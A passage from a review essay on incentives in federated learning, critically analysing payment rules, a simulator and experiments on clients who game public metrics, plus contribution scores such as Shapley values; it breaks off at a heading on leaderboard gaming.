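Rival firms, unlike the clinics above, might gain from each other's mistakes. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) study firms that send estimates of the same average to a server, which averages them. A firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own squared error, where λ measures how much the firm cares about its own accuracy.

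A firm that adds noise to its report knows what it added and can subtract the effect from the server's average. The noise therefore worsens its rivals' estimates but not its own, so the firm always does better by adding more. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which all the manipulations are finite.

They then introduce a payment. Each firm pays

C × (distance between its report and the average report)²

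and the server divides the money equally among the other firms. Suppose there are five firms, and one of them flips a coin to decide whether to add 10 to its true estimate or subtract 10. This moves the average by 2, which raises each rival's expected squared error by 4. The liar's report ends up 8 further from the average, so the squared distance rises by 64. The rivals' squared distances rise by 4 each, because the average has moved away from them.

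| Expected effect on the liar | C = 0.05 | C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from rivals' larger errors | +4 | +4 |
| Extra payment | −3.2 | −6.4 |
| Extra money received from rivals | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Total | +1 | −2 |

With five firms, a firm's best reply to honest reports from the others is to report honestly too, once C exceeds 1/15. For N firms, the threshold is 1/((N − 1)² − 1). The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the lie, because the gain from lying and the payment both grow with its square. A finite payment can therefore stop lying entirely, unlike in the earlier example of a client choosing its intensity of gaming. With two firms, the payment rule never works, because both reports are always equally far from their average and the payments cancel out.

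Honest firms expect to receive as much as they pay, provided none of them knows in advance that its data are unusual. But at C = 0.1, a hospital that knows its patients average 10 points above everyone else's would pay about 6 for telling the truth, and it could pay less by reporting a more typical number. Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who expect to be outliers may choose not to take part, even though their data can be crucial to the model.

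Where payments are not possible, the server can send noisier averages to firms with suspicious reports. Dorner and colleagues had to correct their theorem about this version after a language model was used to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The original theorem allowed a firm to ignore the server's average, rely on its own data and send its rivals unlimited noise. The corrected theorem requires every firm to give the shared estimate at least some weight.

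They also extend the payments to many rounds of training. They prove that large enough payments keep the noise as low as the designer wants, assuming that the loss function is shaped like a single bowl and that clients decide in advance how much noise to add. In experiments on handwritten characters and tweets, where the loss does not have this shape, they let a third of the clients add noise and rewarded them for making the final model worse. With large enough payments, these clients still did best by adding almost none. The result is encouraging, although random noise is a crude form of manipulation.

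### Clients with different patients

Clients can have a reason to distort their updates even if they wish each other well. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single model parameter. The best values for four clients are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third client's loss rises three times as steeply as the others'. Honest training settles at 1.25. If the first client triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's rises from 3.69 to 5.39 and the average loss rises from 2.47 to 2.62.

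In a related game in which every client can scale its report, Chakarov and colleagues find that large groups with very different data can end up with larger errors all round than if everyone had been honest. Their remedy is to charge for large updates. In each round a client pays

C × (squared size of its update − average squared size of the others' updates)

and receives money if the result is negative. They prove that with suitable values of C, honest reporting comes close to maximising a client's payoff when the others are honest, and that the client's best reply is close to honesty.

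But the proof covers only clients that exaggerate their updates or add noise to them. Suppose three clients would each honestly send an update of size 2, but one sends an update of zero instead. The rule pays this free-rider 4C and charges the other two 2C each. Dorner and colleagues' rule would charge the free-rider if the honest updates point in the same direction, because an update of zero is far from the average. Scaling down is a realistic temptation, since clients with poor data prefer to count for less in Chakarov and colleagues' own scaling game.

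*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) aims to give participants an incentive to be truthful while guaranteeing that training converges.

### What a working server would need

To use any of these payment rules, a server must be able to collect the money. It must also know how much clients would pay for accuracy, since a payment that deters one hospital may be trivial for another. Five hospitals under contract could leave deposits with the server, but deposits would be harder to collect from anonymous participants in an open network.

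Choosing C is difficult outside the simplest cases. For gradient training, the formulas depend on properties of the loss function that nobody knows for a large neural network. Dorner and colleagues concede that theory may not suggest a good value for C in such cases. If C is too low, clients still gain by cheating, and if it is too high, honest clients can owe large sums through bad luck. They advise keeping C as low as possible and using the scheme only with firms.

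The server must also see each client's update to calculate that client's payment. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and reveals only their sum, so a federation that uses it for privacy would need another way to compute the payments.

Another assumption is that the other clients report truthfully. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that if a large enough group shifts the average together, its members pay less. Even without such coordination, clients may not settle on the honest equilibrium. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment on similar schemes for online ratings, in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies although an honest equilibrium existed.

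Agreement between clients doesn't show that their updates are useful. If every hospital drops its rare cases because the public test has none, the updates may be very similar and the payments small. These mechanisms protect truthful reporting, but a server that also pays for public test scores would still have the multitask problem.

### Chosen honesty and fixed types

In a model with fixed types, the researcher decides which clients game the metric and then calculates the effect. This is useful for studying how much harm a given share of gaming clients does, or how well a filter works against them. It can also represent clients whose behaviour has nothing to do with money, such as a hospital with a miscalibrated scanner. But the share of gaming clients is an input, so the model cannot predict whether a new bonus would create more of them. In the five-firm example, raising C from 0.05 to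 0.1 turns lying from profitable to unprofitable for every firm, but a model that fixed one firm in five as a liar would have one liar at both settings.

Modelling clients as choosing whether to be honest can also support more optimistic conclusions. Dorner and colleagues point out that when a fixed fraction of clients are saboteurs behaving in the worst possible way, they cause an error that does not shrink as more clients join. When the clients are rational firms and the right payments are in place, errors keep falling roughly in proportion to the number of firms, as they would if everyone were honest.

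That advantage depends on describing the clients' motives correctly. If one of the five firms values its rivals' errors ten times as highly as assumed, the threshold for C rises from 1/15 to 2/3. A server that set C at 0.1 would deter the other four firms, but the fifth would do best to add as much noise as it could. The equilibrium analysis does not estimate the resulting damage, because it assumes that no such firm exists. A researcher would instead have to fix that firm's behaviour and calculate the effect on the model.

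## What simulations with fixed strategies assume and show

Kim and colleagues simulate a federation of clients with fixed behaviour, in which 30% game the metric and the rest are honest. They calculate how much welfare the federation loses and whether sanctions or hidden tests recover any of it. In these runs, sanctions barely help and hidden tests slightly increase the loss. Both results depend heavily on the simulator's limits on what clients can change.

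### What stays the same from round to round

A strategy is stationary if a client follows the same rule in every round and ignores past scores, payments and audits, except to the extent that the current model reflects them. In the simulator, gaming clients favour the kinds of records that the public test over-represents, and neglect or drop records that matter for welfare but barely affect the test. They may also alter their updates to raise the public score.

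| Fixed throughout a run | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Each client's type | A client that starts gaming for a bonus or stops after a fine |
| The share of gaming clients | Gaming that spreads or dies out |
| The gaming rule | A client that changes tricks when the test changes |
| The distribution of each client's data | New patients, equipment or diseases |

A client can still choose a stationary strategy. *Game Theory in Federated Learning* (Wang, 2025) defines a game in which each client picks one level of effort, between a minimum and a maximum, and keeps to it in every round. A better reward can lead the client to pick a different level, but in the simulator, no reward or penalty can turn an honest client into a gaming one, or the reverse.

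It is less clear whether gaming clients can adjust how much they game. Kim and colleagues write in one appendix that gaming clients follow a fixed rule, and in another that both honest and gaming clients use "myopic best responses", meaning each client does whatever benefits it most in the coming round. These descriptions are compatible if clients choose only whether to take part. But the paper's participation model also lets clients choose how intensively to game, and if they do, sanctions could reduce gaming directly. The code in the notebook released with the paper should settle the question, and the published results contain some clues.

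### How clients decide whether to take part

Each client has a threshold, which stands for its computing costs, privacy concerns and other reasons to stay out. After every round, it works out how much it would gain by joining the next one, given the share of clients that have just taken part. It joins if the gain is at least as large as its threshold. This gives a rule for the whole federation:

next round's participation = share of clients whose threshold is no higher than the gain

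The gain itself depends on participation, because a model trained by more clients is usually more useful. Small changes can therefore feed on themselves.

Suppose the gain, in suitable units, equals the last round's participation rate. 20% of hospitals always join, 20% never do, and the other 60% have thresholds spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. If 55% of the hospitals take part in one round, 65% take part in the next and 80% in every round after that. If the federation starts at 45% instead, participation falls to 35% and then to 20%, where it stays.

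The tipping point is 50%. A federation exactly at that level would stay there, but any small disturbance would push it towards 80% or 20%. In the example, each percentage point lost near the tipping point leads to the loss of three more in the next round. Kim and colleagues use the term "domino exit" for a fall through a tipping point to the lower level.

They prove that tipping points cannot occur if every change in participation leads to a change in the next round that is smaller by at least some fixed proportion. If the 60% in the example had thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, a drop of one percentage point in participation would lead to a drop of only 0.6 points in the next round. Participation would then settle at 50% from any starting level.

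This model describes averages, which can mislead in small federations. With five hospitals, each one that joins or leaves changes participation by 20 percentage points. If three are taking part and one leaves, participation drops from 60% to 40%, past the tipping point in the first version of the example.

The model also assumes that all clients gain equally from taking part and differ only in their thresholds. This fits poorly with a federation of honest and gaming clients, since a gaming client presumably games because it gains more that way.

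To prevent a collapse, Kim and colleagues propose switching to a safer policy, such as one with stronger audits, when participation gets close to a tipping point. Their proof assumes that the switch happens at a set distance above the tipping point, so the operator must know where that point is. The practical alarm they describe instead goes off only when participation is falling and volatile, and suspicious behaviour is also linked across clients. If several hospitals left because they were short of staff, there might be no suspicious behaviour to link, so the alarm would not go off.

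### Results with 30% gaming clients

The main comparison is between a run with only honest clients and one in which 30% of clients game the metric. The figures are averages over the later rounds, after the simulation has stabilised.

| | All honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare (W) | 0.952 | 0.325 |
| Metric (M) | 0.952 | 0.358 |
| Participation | 0.952 | 0.638 |

The Price of Gaming is 0.658, so the federation loses about two thirds of its welfare. Kim and colleagues say that the metric and participation "still look healthy" in the second run, which seems too generous, since the metric falls by 62% and participation by a third. An operator who had seen the federation working honestly would notice at once. One who hadn't would see a metric that overstates welfare by about a tenth. The metric and welfare both fall in the simulator, with the metric falling slightly less, so the simulator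 doesn't show a metric rising while the model gets worse.

In the honest run, welfare, the metric and participation are all 0.952. According to the paper, welfare is the model's performance on the cases people care about, the metric is its performance on a different mix of cases, and participation is the share of clients taking part. Three separately measured quantities would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places. The simulator probably calculates welfare from participation, so that the two are equal when nobody games, and then adds any inflation from gaming to get the metric.

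If so, the simulator treats every missing client as a proportional loss of welfare, whereas real models usually gain less from each additional client. In the earlier example of accuracy shaping, losing a third of the ten hospitals' records would reduce the shared model's accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.2%. The loss could be much greater if the departing hospitals were the only ones with certain kinds of patients, but the simulator's averages do not show whether they were.

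The assumption has a large effect on the main result. Welfare falls by 0.627 in total. If welfare equals participation when there is no gaming, clients staying away account for 0.314 of that fall, and lower welfare per participating client accounts for the other 0.313. In the paper's neural-network experiment, where every client takes part in every round, the same share of gaming clients lowers welfare by only about 4%.

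The paper's tables give only total participation, not how many clients of each type leave. If only honest clients leave, gaming clients make up 47% of the participants in the second run (0.30 / 0.638 = 0.47). If both types leave at the same rate, the gaming clients' share stays at 30%. The difference matters because an operator facing the first case would want to win back honest clients before doing anything else.

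### Stronger sanctions

Kim and colleagues next vary the sanction strength α while keeping 30% of clients as gamers. The fourth column below, which is not in their table, divides welfare by participation.

| α | Welfare | Participation | Welfare / participation | PoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.637 | 0.50 | 0.668 |
| 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.636 | 0.50 | 0.665 |
| 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.638 | 0.51 | 0.658 |
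| 1.0 | 0.332 | 0.636 | 0.52 | 0.651 |
| 1.5 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 0.54 | 0.643 |

A fivefold increase in sanctions reduces the PoG by only 2.5 percentage points. The paper interprets this as a safe range, where sanctions are close to deterring gaming but still too weak to discourage useful cooperation. The results establish neither claim. Even the strongest sanction leaves a loss of 64%, so the sweep gives little idea of where deterrence would begin. The simulated clients have no way to cooperate, so their steady participation is no evidence that sanctions would leave cooperation intact.

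Welfare improves a little, although slightly fewer clients take part. Either honest clients replace some of the gaming ones, or the gaming clients distort their training less. The published table for this sweep omits the metric, which might have helped to distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't report how much results varied between random seeds, so the smallest differences in participation may be noise.

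### The same sanction when clients can choose

The earlier sanction example, in which honesty pays better once α exceeds 0.4, shows how much can depend on fixing the types. A client there earns 1 by training honestly and 1.2 − 0.5α by gaming. To keep the arithmetic simple, let honest clients have no exposure and let welfare be the share of clients that train honestly. (The example's α is on a different scale from the simulator's.)

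| α | Types fixed, 30% gaming | Identical clients choose | Clients with different gains choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

With fixed types, welfare is 0.70 whatever the sanction. If identical clients choose freely, they all game when the sanction is below the threshold and all train honestly when it is above. In the last column, the extra reward from gaming is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 across clients, so each has its own threshold and welfare rises gradually with the sanction.

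If clients can choose their strategies, the fixed-type model therefore underestimates the welfare loss at α = 0.2 and overestimates it at α = 0.6. It predicts a 30% loss in both cases, but identical clients would destroy all of the federation's welfare in the first and none in the second. An operator who relied on the model would conclude that sanctions were useless and might abandon one that would have worked.

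The last column is probably the most realistic of the three, and it is a reason to be cautious when interpreting the shape of a curve. The gradual improvement in the simulator's sanction sweep could come from clients with different incentives changing their behaviour one after another, or equally from clients of fixed types joining and leaving.

Letting fixed types leave doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a client that leaves the federation gets 0. A gaming client that can also train honestly will do so once α exceeds 0.4. One that can only game or leave will keep gaming until 1.2 − 0.5α falls below 0, which requires α to exceed 2.4. The sanction must then be six times as strong, and it removes the client and its data from the federation instead of getting the client to train honestly. This may partly explain why sanctions look so weak in the simulator.

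### Less weight on the public test

The simulator's other sweep reduces the public test's weight ρ in the paid score. The "Gap / ρ" column is again an addition.

| ρ | Welfare | Metric | Gap (M − W) | Gap / ρ | Participation | PoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.341 | 0.399 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| 0.8 | 0.331 | 0.376 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.358 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.638 | 0.658 |
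| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.339 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.320 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.603 | 0.675 |

Cutting the public weight from 1.0 to 0.2 shrinks the gap between the metric and welfare by about four fifths. This looks like a success for hidden tests, but most of it follows from the formula for the paid score. If the hidden test measures welfare exactly, then

M − W = ρ × (public score − W)

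Dividing the gap by ρ therefore gives the amount by which the public score exceeds welfare. This amount hardly changes, from 0.058 when the public test determines the whole score to 0.055 when it determines a fifth. Lowering ρ reduces the weight of the inflated public score, but the clients still inflate it by about the same amount.

The steady inflation is the best evidence of how clients respond in the simulator. At ρ = 0.2, raising the public score raises a client's paid score only a fifth as much as at ρ = 1. A client that could choose how much to game would normally game less at the lower ρ, unless gaming cost it nothing. The steady inflation therefore suggests that the gaming rule is fixed and that clients respond mainly by joining or leaving, though it doesn't rule out some adjustment of intensity.

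The PoG rises at every step, from 0.642 to 0.675. An operator relying on the theory would expect it to fall, because Kim and colleagues claim that a lower public weight cannot raise the manipulability index and that a lower index limits the worst-case PoG. The honest benchmark stays close to 0.952 throughout, so changes in it do not explain the rise.

The sweep shows that a policy meant to make the metric harder to manipulate can coincide with a larger loss of welfare, as the flaw in the proof allows. This doesn't formally refute the theory, because the sweep doesn't measure the index and reports average outcomes for a fixed mixture of clients, whereas the theory concerns the worst outcome when clients choose their best responses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tests alone may make welfare worse, but their claim elsewhere that the simulations match the theory's predictions is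 harder to accept for this sweep.

The fall in welfare likely comes almost entirely from lower participation, since welfare divided by participation stays at 0.51 in every row. The reward depends on the metric M, which is lower when the inflated public score counts for less. Clients then receive smaller rewards on average, and those with high thresholds leave. Their departure lowers welfare and the metric further, which reduces rewards again.

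An operator could break this cycle by raising the rate of pay as the public weight falls. The metric drops by about 20% between the top and bottom rows, but the sweep both changes what the server rewards and cuts clients' pay. A simulation that compensated clients for the lost pay would show whether hidden tests are harmful in themselves.

Judging a policy by the gap between M and W can also be misleading, because the row of the table with the narrowest gap has the lowest welfare.

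### When fixed strategies are a reasonable assumption

Fixed strategies make it easier to attribute a result to a policy. If a simulation changes only the sanction and the gaming clients keep following the same rule, differences in welfare come from the sanction and from chance. If clients learn from experience, the results also depend on how fast they learn and what they believed at the start, and a researcher could get very different outcomes by adjusting those settings.

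Simulations with fixed strategies are also easier to repeat. Another team can rerun a simulation in which 30% of clients drop certain records in every round, but would need far more detail to reproduce one in which clients "adapt to incentives".

Fixed behaviour over a few months may also be realistic for many organisations. A hospital's choice of training records depends on its staff, software and agreements with the federation. It might review these once a year, while the federation completes dozens of training rounds between reviews. Keeping effort steady can also be sensible. If the cost of effort in each round is its square, ten units of effort cost 20 when spread evenly over five rounds and 100 when concentrated in one.

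These arguments support holding behaviour constant during a training run, but not when the operator changes the payment rule, because a hospital that reviews its practices once a year can still respond to a new bonus at the next review. Kim and colleagues use their model for this kind of comparison between policies, although they caution that its thresholds and trends are qualitative rather than precise predictions.

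A fixed-type simulator could still be useful for comparing policies if researchers ran it with many shares of gaming clients. They could estimate separately how many clients would game under each payment rule, then look up the loss for that share. In the table of sanctions above, when clients have different gains, 75% of them would game at α = 0.2 and 25% at α = 0.6. Runs with those two shares would compare the sanctions better than two runs at 30%. If the reward from gaming depends on how many others are doing it, the researchers would have to repeat the calculation until the share they put into the simulator matched the share its payoffs would produce.

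## What experiments in real federated training found

Kim and colleagues also trained a real neural network on Fashion-MNIST. As in the simulator, they decided in advance which clients would game and how, and they paid nobody.

### Ignoring half of the classes

Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of clothing, spread evenly over ten classes. Kim and colleagues used accuracy on classes 0 to 4 (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats) as the public metric M. They used accuracy on classes 5 to 9 (sandals, shirts, trainers, bags and ankle boots) as welfare W, which the server measured on a test that clients did not see. All 30 clients had some pictures of every class and took part in all 40 rounds.

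In the first run, every client trained honestly. In the second, nine clients discarded their pictures of classes 5 to 9, or gave them very little weight, and concentrated on the classes in the public test. Both runs used the same random seeds and other settings.

| Accuracy, average of the last ten rounds | All honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public test, classes 0 to 4 (M) | 0.868 | 0.972 |
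| Hidden test, classes 5 to 9 (W) | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| Full test, all ten classes | 0.877 | 0.888 |

The PoG is 0.040, meaning that gaming reduced the federation's welfare by 4%. In the simulator the metric fell along with welfare, but here it rose by ten points. Accuracy over all ten classes also rose, so an operator who watched only those two numbers would think the model had improved.

The loss is small partly because 21 honest clients kept training on all ten classes. The nine gaming clients may also have had less than 30% of the influence, because the server weights updates by the amount of data. If it counted only the pictures each client used, the gaming clients had about 18% of the weight.

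Part of the gain on the public test did not carry over to new pictures. The paper does not report accuracy on the test pictures of classes 0 to 4, but it can be worked out from the other results. Half of the 10,000 test pictures belong to classes 0 to 4 and half to classes 5 to 9, so accuracy on the full test is the average of the two halves. Accuracy on classes 0 to 4 must therefore have been about 2 × 0.877 − 0.898 = 0.856 in the honest run and 2 × 0.888 − 0.862 = 0.914 in the gaming run. That is an improvement of 5.8 points, compared with 10.4 points on the public test.

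Some of the public pictures probably got into training, since dropping sandals and bags would not by itself make the public pictures easier than other pictures of the same classes. Kim and colleagues also describe the gaming clients as overfitting to the public test. In two follow-up experiments, gaming raised public accuracy only to about 0.91, close to the calculated 0.914.

Much of the genuine improvement may arise because shirts are easy to confuse with T-shirts, pullovers and coats. A network trained on fewer shirts will predict "shirt" less often and so mislabel fewer coats.

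### Whether the gaming did any harm

On the 10,000 test pictures, the model from the gaming run made about 180 more mistakes on classes 5 to 9 than the honest model, and about 290 fewer on classes 0 to 4. If welfare were accuracy over all ten classes, the PoG would be −1.3% and the nine clients would look like useful specialists. Their behaviour reduces welfare only if classes 5 to 9 make up more than about 62% of the welfare measure.

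Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of welfare is a value judgement. It is sensible for the applications they have in mind, where minority or safety-critical cases matter most. A hospital might accept several extra mistakes on common conditions to avoid missing one rare cancer. But the experiment shows a shift of effort between two equally large groups, because classes 5 to 9 make up half of Fashion-MNIST. If the neglected cases were rare, the honest clients would have fewer of them to make up for the missing data, and the loss could be larger.

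The experiment also doesn't show that a client would choose to game. The public test evaluates the shared model, and Kim and colleagues don't calculate how much a single client would earn by switching from honest training to gaming. They still describe the outcome as an equilibrium that self-interest can produce. Testing that claim would require a payment rule and a comparison of what one client earns under each strategy.

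They repeated the experiment with 20% and 40% gaming clients, with other random seeds and with a different choice of neglected classes. They report that the pattern persisted and that the PoG grew with the share of gaming clients, but give no figures for these checks.

### Privacy noise

Updates can reveal information about individual records, so some federations obscure them. In a follow-up, Kim and colleagues shrink any update whose overall size exceeds a limit and then add random noise to it. This imitates differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one record or client, but they do not calculate how strong a guarantee their noise would give.

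The last column below is an addition. It compares each gaming run with the honest run at the same noise level.

| Noise level | Honest W | Gaming W | Published PoG | PoG at the same noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8831 | 0.8289 | 0.0545 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 0.8802 | 0.8290 | 0.0544 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.8440 | 0.7807 | 0.1095 | 0.075 |

The published PoG doubles between the lowest and highest noise levels. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise makes gaming more harmful by weakening the signals available for governance, but about four fifths of the increase would have happened without any gaming. They compare every gaming run with an honest run without noise, so their PoG includes the harm that noise does to any federation. Over the same range of noise, welfare falls by 0.048 in the gaming runs and by 0.039 in the honest ones.

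Weaker governance can't explain the rest of the increase either, because the experiment has no audits or sanctions for the noise to weaken. Perhaps noise does more damage to classes 5 to 9 when fewer clients supply information about them. This remaining increase could also be due to chance, since the loss from gaming dips slightly at the middle noise level and the table doesn't show how much results vary between random seeds.

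The published PoG figures also don't match their stated reference, the honest run without noise. That run's welfare was 0.8831, which would give a PoG of 0.061 at the lowest noise level and 0.116 at the highest, but the published values are 0.0545 and 0.1095. All three published values fit a reference welfare of about 0.877, so the calculation probably used a different honest run.

The choice of reference can change the sign of the PoG. Kim and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, and obtained a PoG of −0.32 under one defence. They attribute the negative value to a poor reference run rather than to any benefit from the attack.

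### A better-aligned metric

Another follow-up mixes accuracy on classes 5 to 9 into the public metric, so that M and W have more in common.

| Share of classes 5 to 9 in the metric | Honest W | Gaming W | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8917 | 0.8396 | 0.0521 |
| 30% | 0.8863 | 0.8470 | 0.0393 |
| 60% | 0.8800 | 0.8511 | 0.0289 |

The welfare loss falls by almost half, which Kim and colleagues regard as consistent with weaker incentives to game. However, half of that change comes from a 0.0117 drop in welfare in the honest runs. Honest clients train on all their data whatever the metric, so changing the metric should not affect them. If the drop is random variation between runs, that variation is about as large as the 0.0115 improvement in the gaming runs. Measured against the average of the three honest runs, the loss falls only from 0.046 to 0.035.

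The gaming clients also probably followed the same rule throughout and did not respond to the new metric. If accuracy on the public pictures of classes 5 to 9 is close to W, the published values of M imply an accuracy on classes 0 to 4 of 0.910, 0.910 and 0.908 in the three gaming runs. Clients that had moved effort back to classes 5 to 9 should have lost some accuracy on classes 0 to 4. The gap between M and W probably narrows largely because the formula gives less weight to classes 0 to 4, as happened with the public weight in the simulator.

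A better metric might still deter gaming, since it gives clients a reason to keep the neglected pictures. An experiment could test this only if its clients could change how they train.

### Auditing some of the clients

An operator who cannot measure welfare across the whole federation might estimate it by auditing a few clients. Kim and colleagues ran six kinds of gaming, which they call profiles, and measured accuracy on classes 5 to 9 with held-out data from every client. They then estimated the PoG from random samples of clients and compared these estimates with the full measurement.

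| Clients audited | Rank correlation | Typical error in the PoG |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.771 | 0.0222 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.0106 |
| 50% | 0.771 | 0.0060 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the audits put the six profiles in exactly the right order of harm. Six profiles are too few to compare audit rates reliably, because swapping two neighbours in the correct order lowers the correlation to 0.943, and swapping the second and fourth lowers it to 0.771. One such swap could explain why auditing a quarter of the clients appears to work better than auditing half, which makes little sense as an effect of auditing.

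The typical error is more informative, and it falls steadily as the server audits more clients. When the server audits 10% of clients, this error is more than half the PoG in the main experiment, so the estimate could easily miss a loss of that size or double it. Kim and colleagues also tested an alarm triggered when the estimated PoG exceeds 5%. It never missed a harmful profile, but at every audit rate it gave one false alarm among the six profiles. They attribute the false alarms to profiles whose true PoG was close to the limit.

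These estimates require an honest run for comparison, which the operator of a live federation usually doesn't have. They also can't identify the gaming clients. All clients share one model, so an audit would find the same drop in accuracy on an honest hospital's test data as on a gaming hospital's.

### Whether contribution scores recognise poor data

To reward or punish individual clients, the server needs a score for each. Many schemes use the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It measures how much adding a client improves the model, averaged over every order in which the clients could be added.

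Suppose an untrained model is right 10% of the time. Hospital A's data alone would raise accuracy to 70%, hospital B's alone to 60%, and both together to 80%. A adds 60 points if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 40 points. B adds 50 or 10, so its Shapley value is 30. The two values add up to the full improvement of 70 points.

There are 32 possible groups to evaluate with five clients and more than a billion with 30. Practical methods therefore combine the updates from a single training run instead of training a new model for each group, and many evaluate only some of the groups. Leave-one-out, a score that takes less computation, measures only how much worse the full group would do without the client. In the example, it gives A 20 points and B 10.

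In *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020) simulated clients that deliberately sent low-quality updates. They found a trade-off between how much computation a contribution score needs and how well it detects them.

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test, which is clearer because it controls how bad each client's data are. Five clients trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The first had correct labels, and the other four had a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their labels replaced at random, respectively. Pejo and colleagues ran the experiment ten times and compared a Shapley approximation with a score based on how closely the direction of each client's update matches that of the combined update. They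 scaled the scores to add up to 1.

| Labels replaced at random | Shapley approximation | Similarity score | Similarity score with Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.215 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.212 |

With ordinary averaging, the similarity score ranks the clients correctly. The Shapley approximation gives its highest score to a client with three quarters of its labels replaced, and Pejo and colleagues say its scores "appeared arbitrary". Those scores also varied between repeats, typically by 13% to 29% of a client's average score. If a federation paid clients by this score after a single training run, their payments could depend more on luck than on the quality of their data.

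How well the similarity score works depends on how the server combines the updates. Krum, the robust rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, almost reverses the ranking of clients. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum does not choose reliably when nearly every client has bad data. If it picks an update from a client with many wrong labels, similar clients will score well. Under Zeno, another robust rule, the client with correct labels came third, behind those with 25% and 50% random labels, though Pejo and colleagues say the score worked well here.

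Even a correct ranking may lead to odd payments. If the five clients divided 1,000 euros in proportion to their similarity scores under ordinary averaging, the client with correct labels would get 215 euros and the one with entirely random labels 173. An operator could pay only for scores above a minimum, but would have to know where to set it.

When the clients had unequal amounts of data, the similarity score closely followed the size of each client's dataset. The Shapley approximation stayed near one fifth for every client, and its lowest score under ordinary averaging, 0.187, went to the client with 51% of the data. Pejo and colleagues take this as a sign that the approximation measures quality rather than quantity. That is hard to accept, because it also missed large differences in quality in the label test, and a score that gives every client about a fifth will look stable in most tests.

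A test with a saboteur, a client that trained on deliberately wrong labels, gave a similar contrast. The similarity score ranked the saboteur last under all three aggregation rules tested. Under Zeno, the Shapley approximation gave it the highest average score, although the margin was well within what chance could produce. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust rule can weaken a harmful update so much that the score no longer reflects the harm. A federation that adopted such a rule to protect its model could therefore make its contribution scores less useful. Pejo and colleagues also found that clients can manipulate these scores, though they assumed an attacker that knew the server's test data and could see the other clients' updates.

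These results are evidence against the approximation that Pejo and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence against Shapley values in general. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) calls the Shapley value "a reliable indicator of data quality" and computes it exactly, which is feasible for a handful of organisations. It reasons that better data lead to more useful updates. Running the label test with exact values would be a good way to settle the disagreement, since five clients require only 32 evaluations per round. More sampling might also help. *FedRandom* (2026) treats the instability of Shapley-based scores as a known problem and generates many more samples for estimating each client's contribution.

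Secure aggregation rules out both remedies in their usual form, because the server never sees the separate updates. A client can still subtract its own update from the combined model and calculate its leave-one-out score, but the server then has to trust the client's report. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a score called Everybody-Else, which relies only on other clients' reports. The paper reports that, in tests on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, its new scores came closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did and were better at detecting misbehaviour.

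Everybody-Else does not require that a client that adds nothing receive nothing. If clients' contributions add up, the formula in a federation of five pays 18.75% of the total to a client that contributed nothing and 25% to one that contributed everything. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Such a score could still rank clients correctly, but it would give them little reason to improve their data.

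Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also assume that clients train honestly and are tempted to cheat only when they report scores. Pejo and colleagues test random labels, unequal datasets and sabotage. Neither study covers clients like the nine in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, which had correct labels but ignored half of the classes. A Shapley value calculated from accuracy on classes 0 to 4 would probably reward such a client. A similarity score might penalise it, but only if most clients were honest.

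*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) argues for scoring clients on their contributions to several goals, including the model's performance, reliability and resilience. For the Fashion-MNIST clients, a separate score for classes 5 to 9 would be more relevant, provided the server had representative test images of those classes that clients could not train on.

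## Gaming on leaderboards and in paid open training networks

In the training experiments above, researchers decided which clients would game the metric and how. Companies on public leaderboards and strangers who train a model together for pay decide for themselves whether and how to game a metric. Companies on a leaderboard don't share a model, so they aren't doing federated learning, but they too are tempted to raise a score that other people rely on.

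### Keeping the best of many scores

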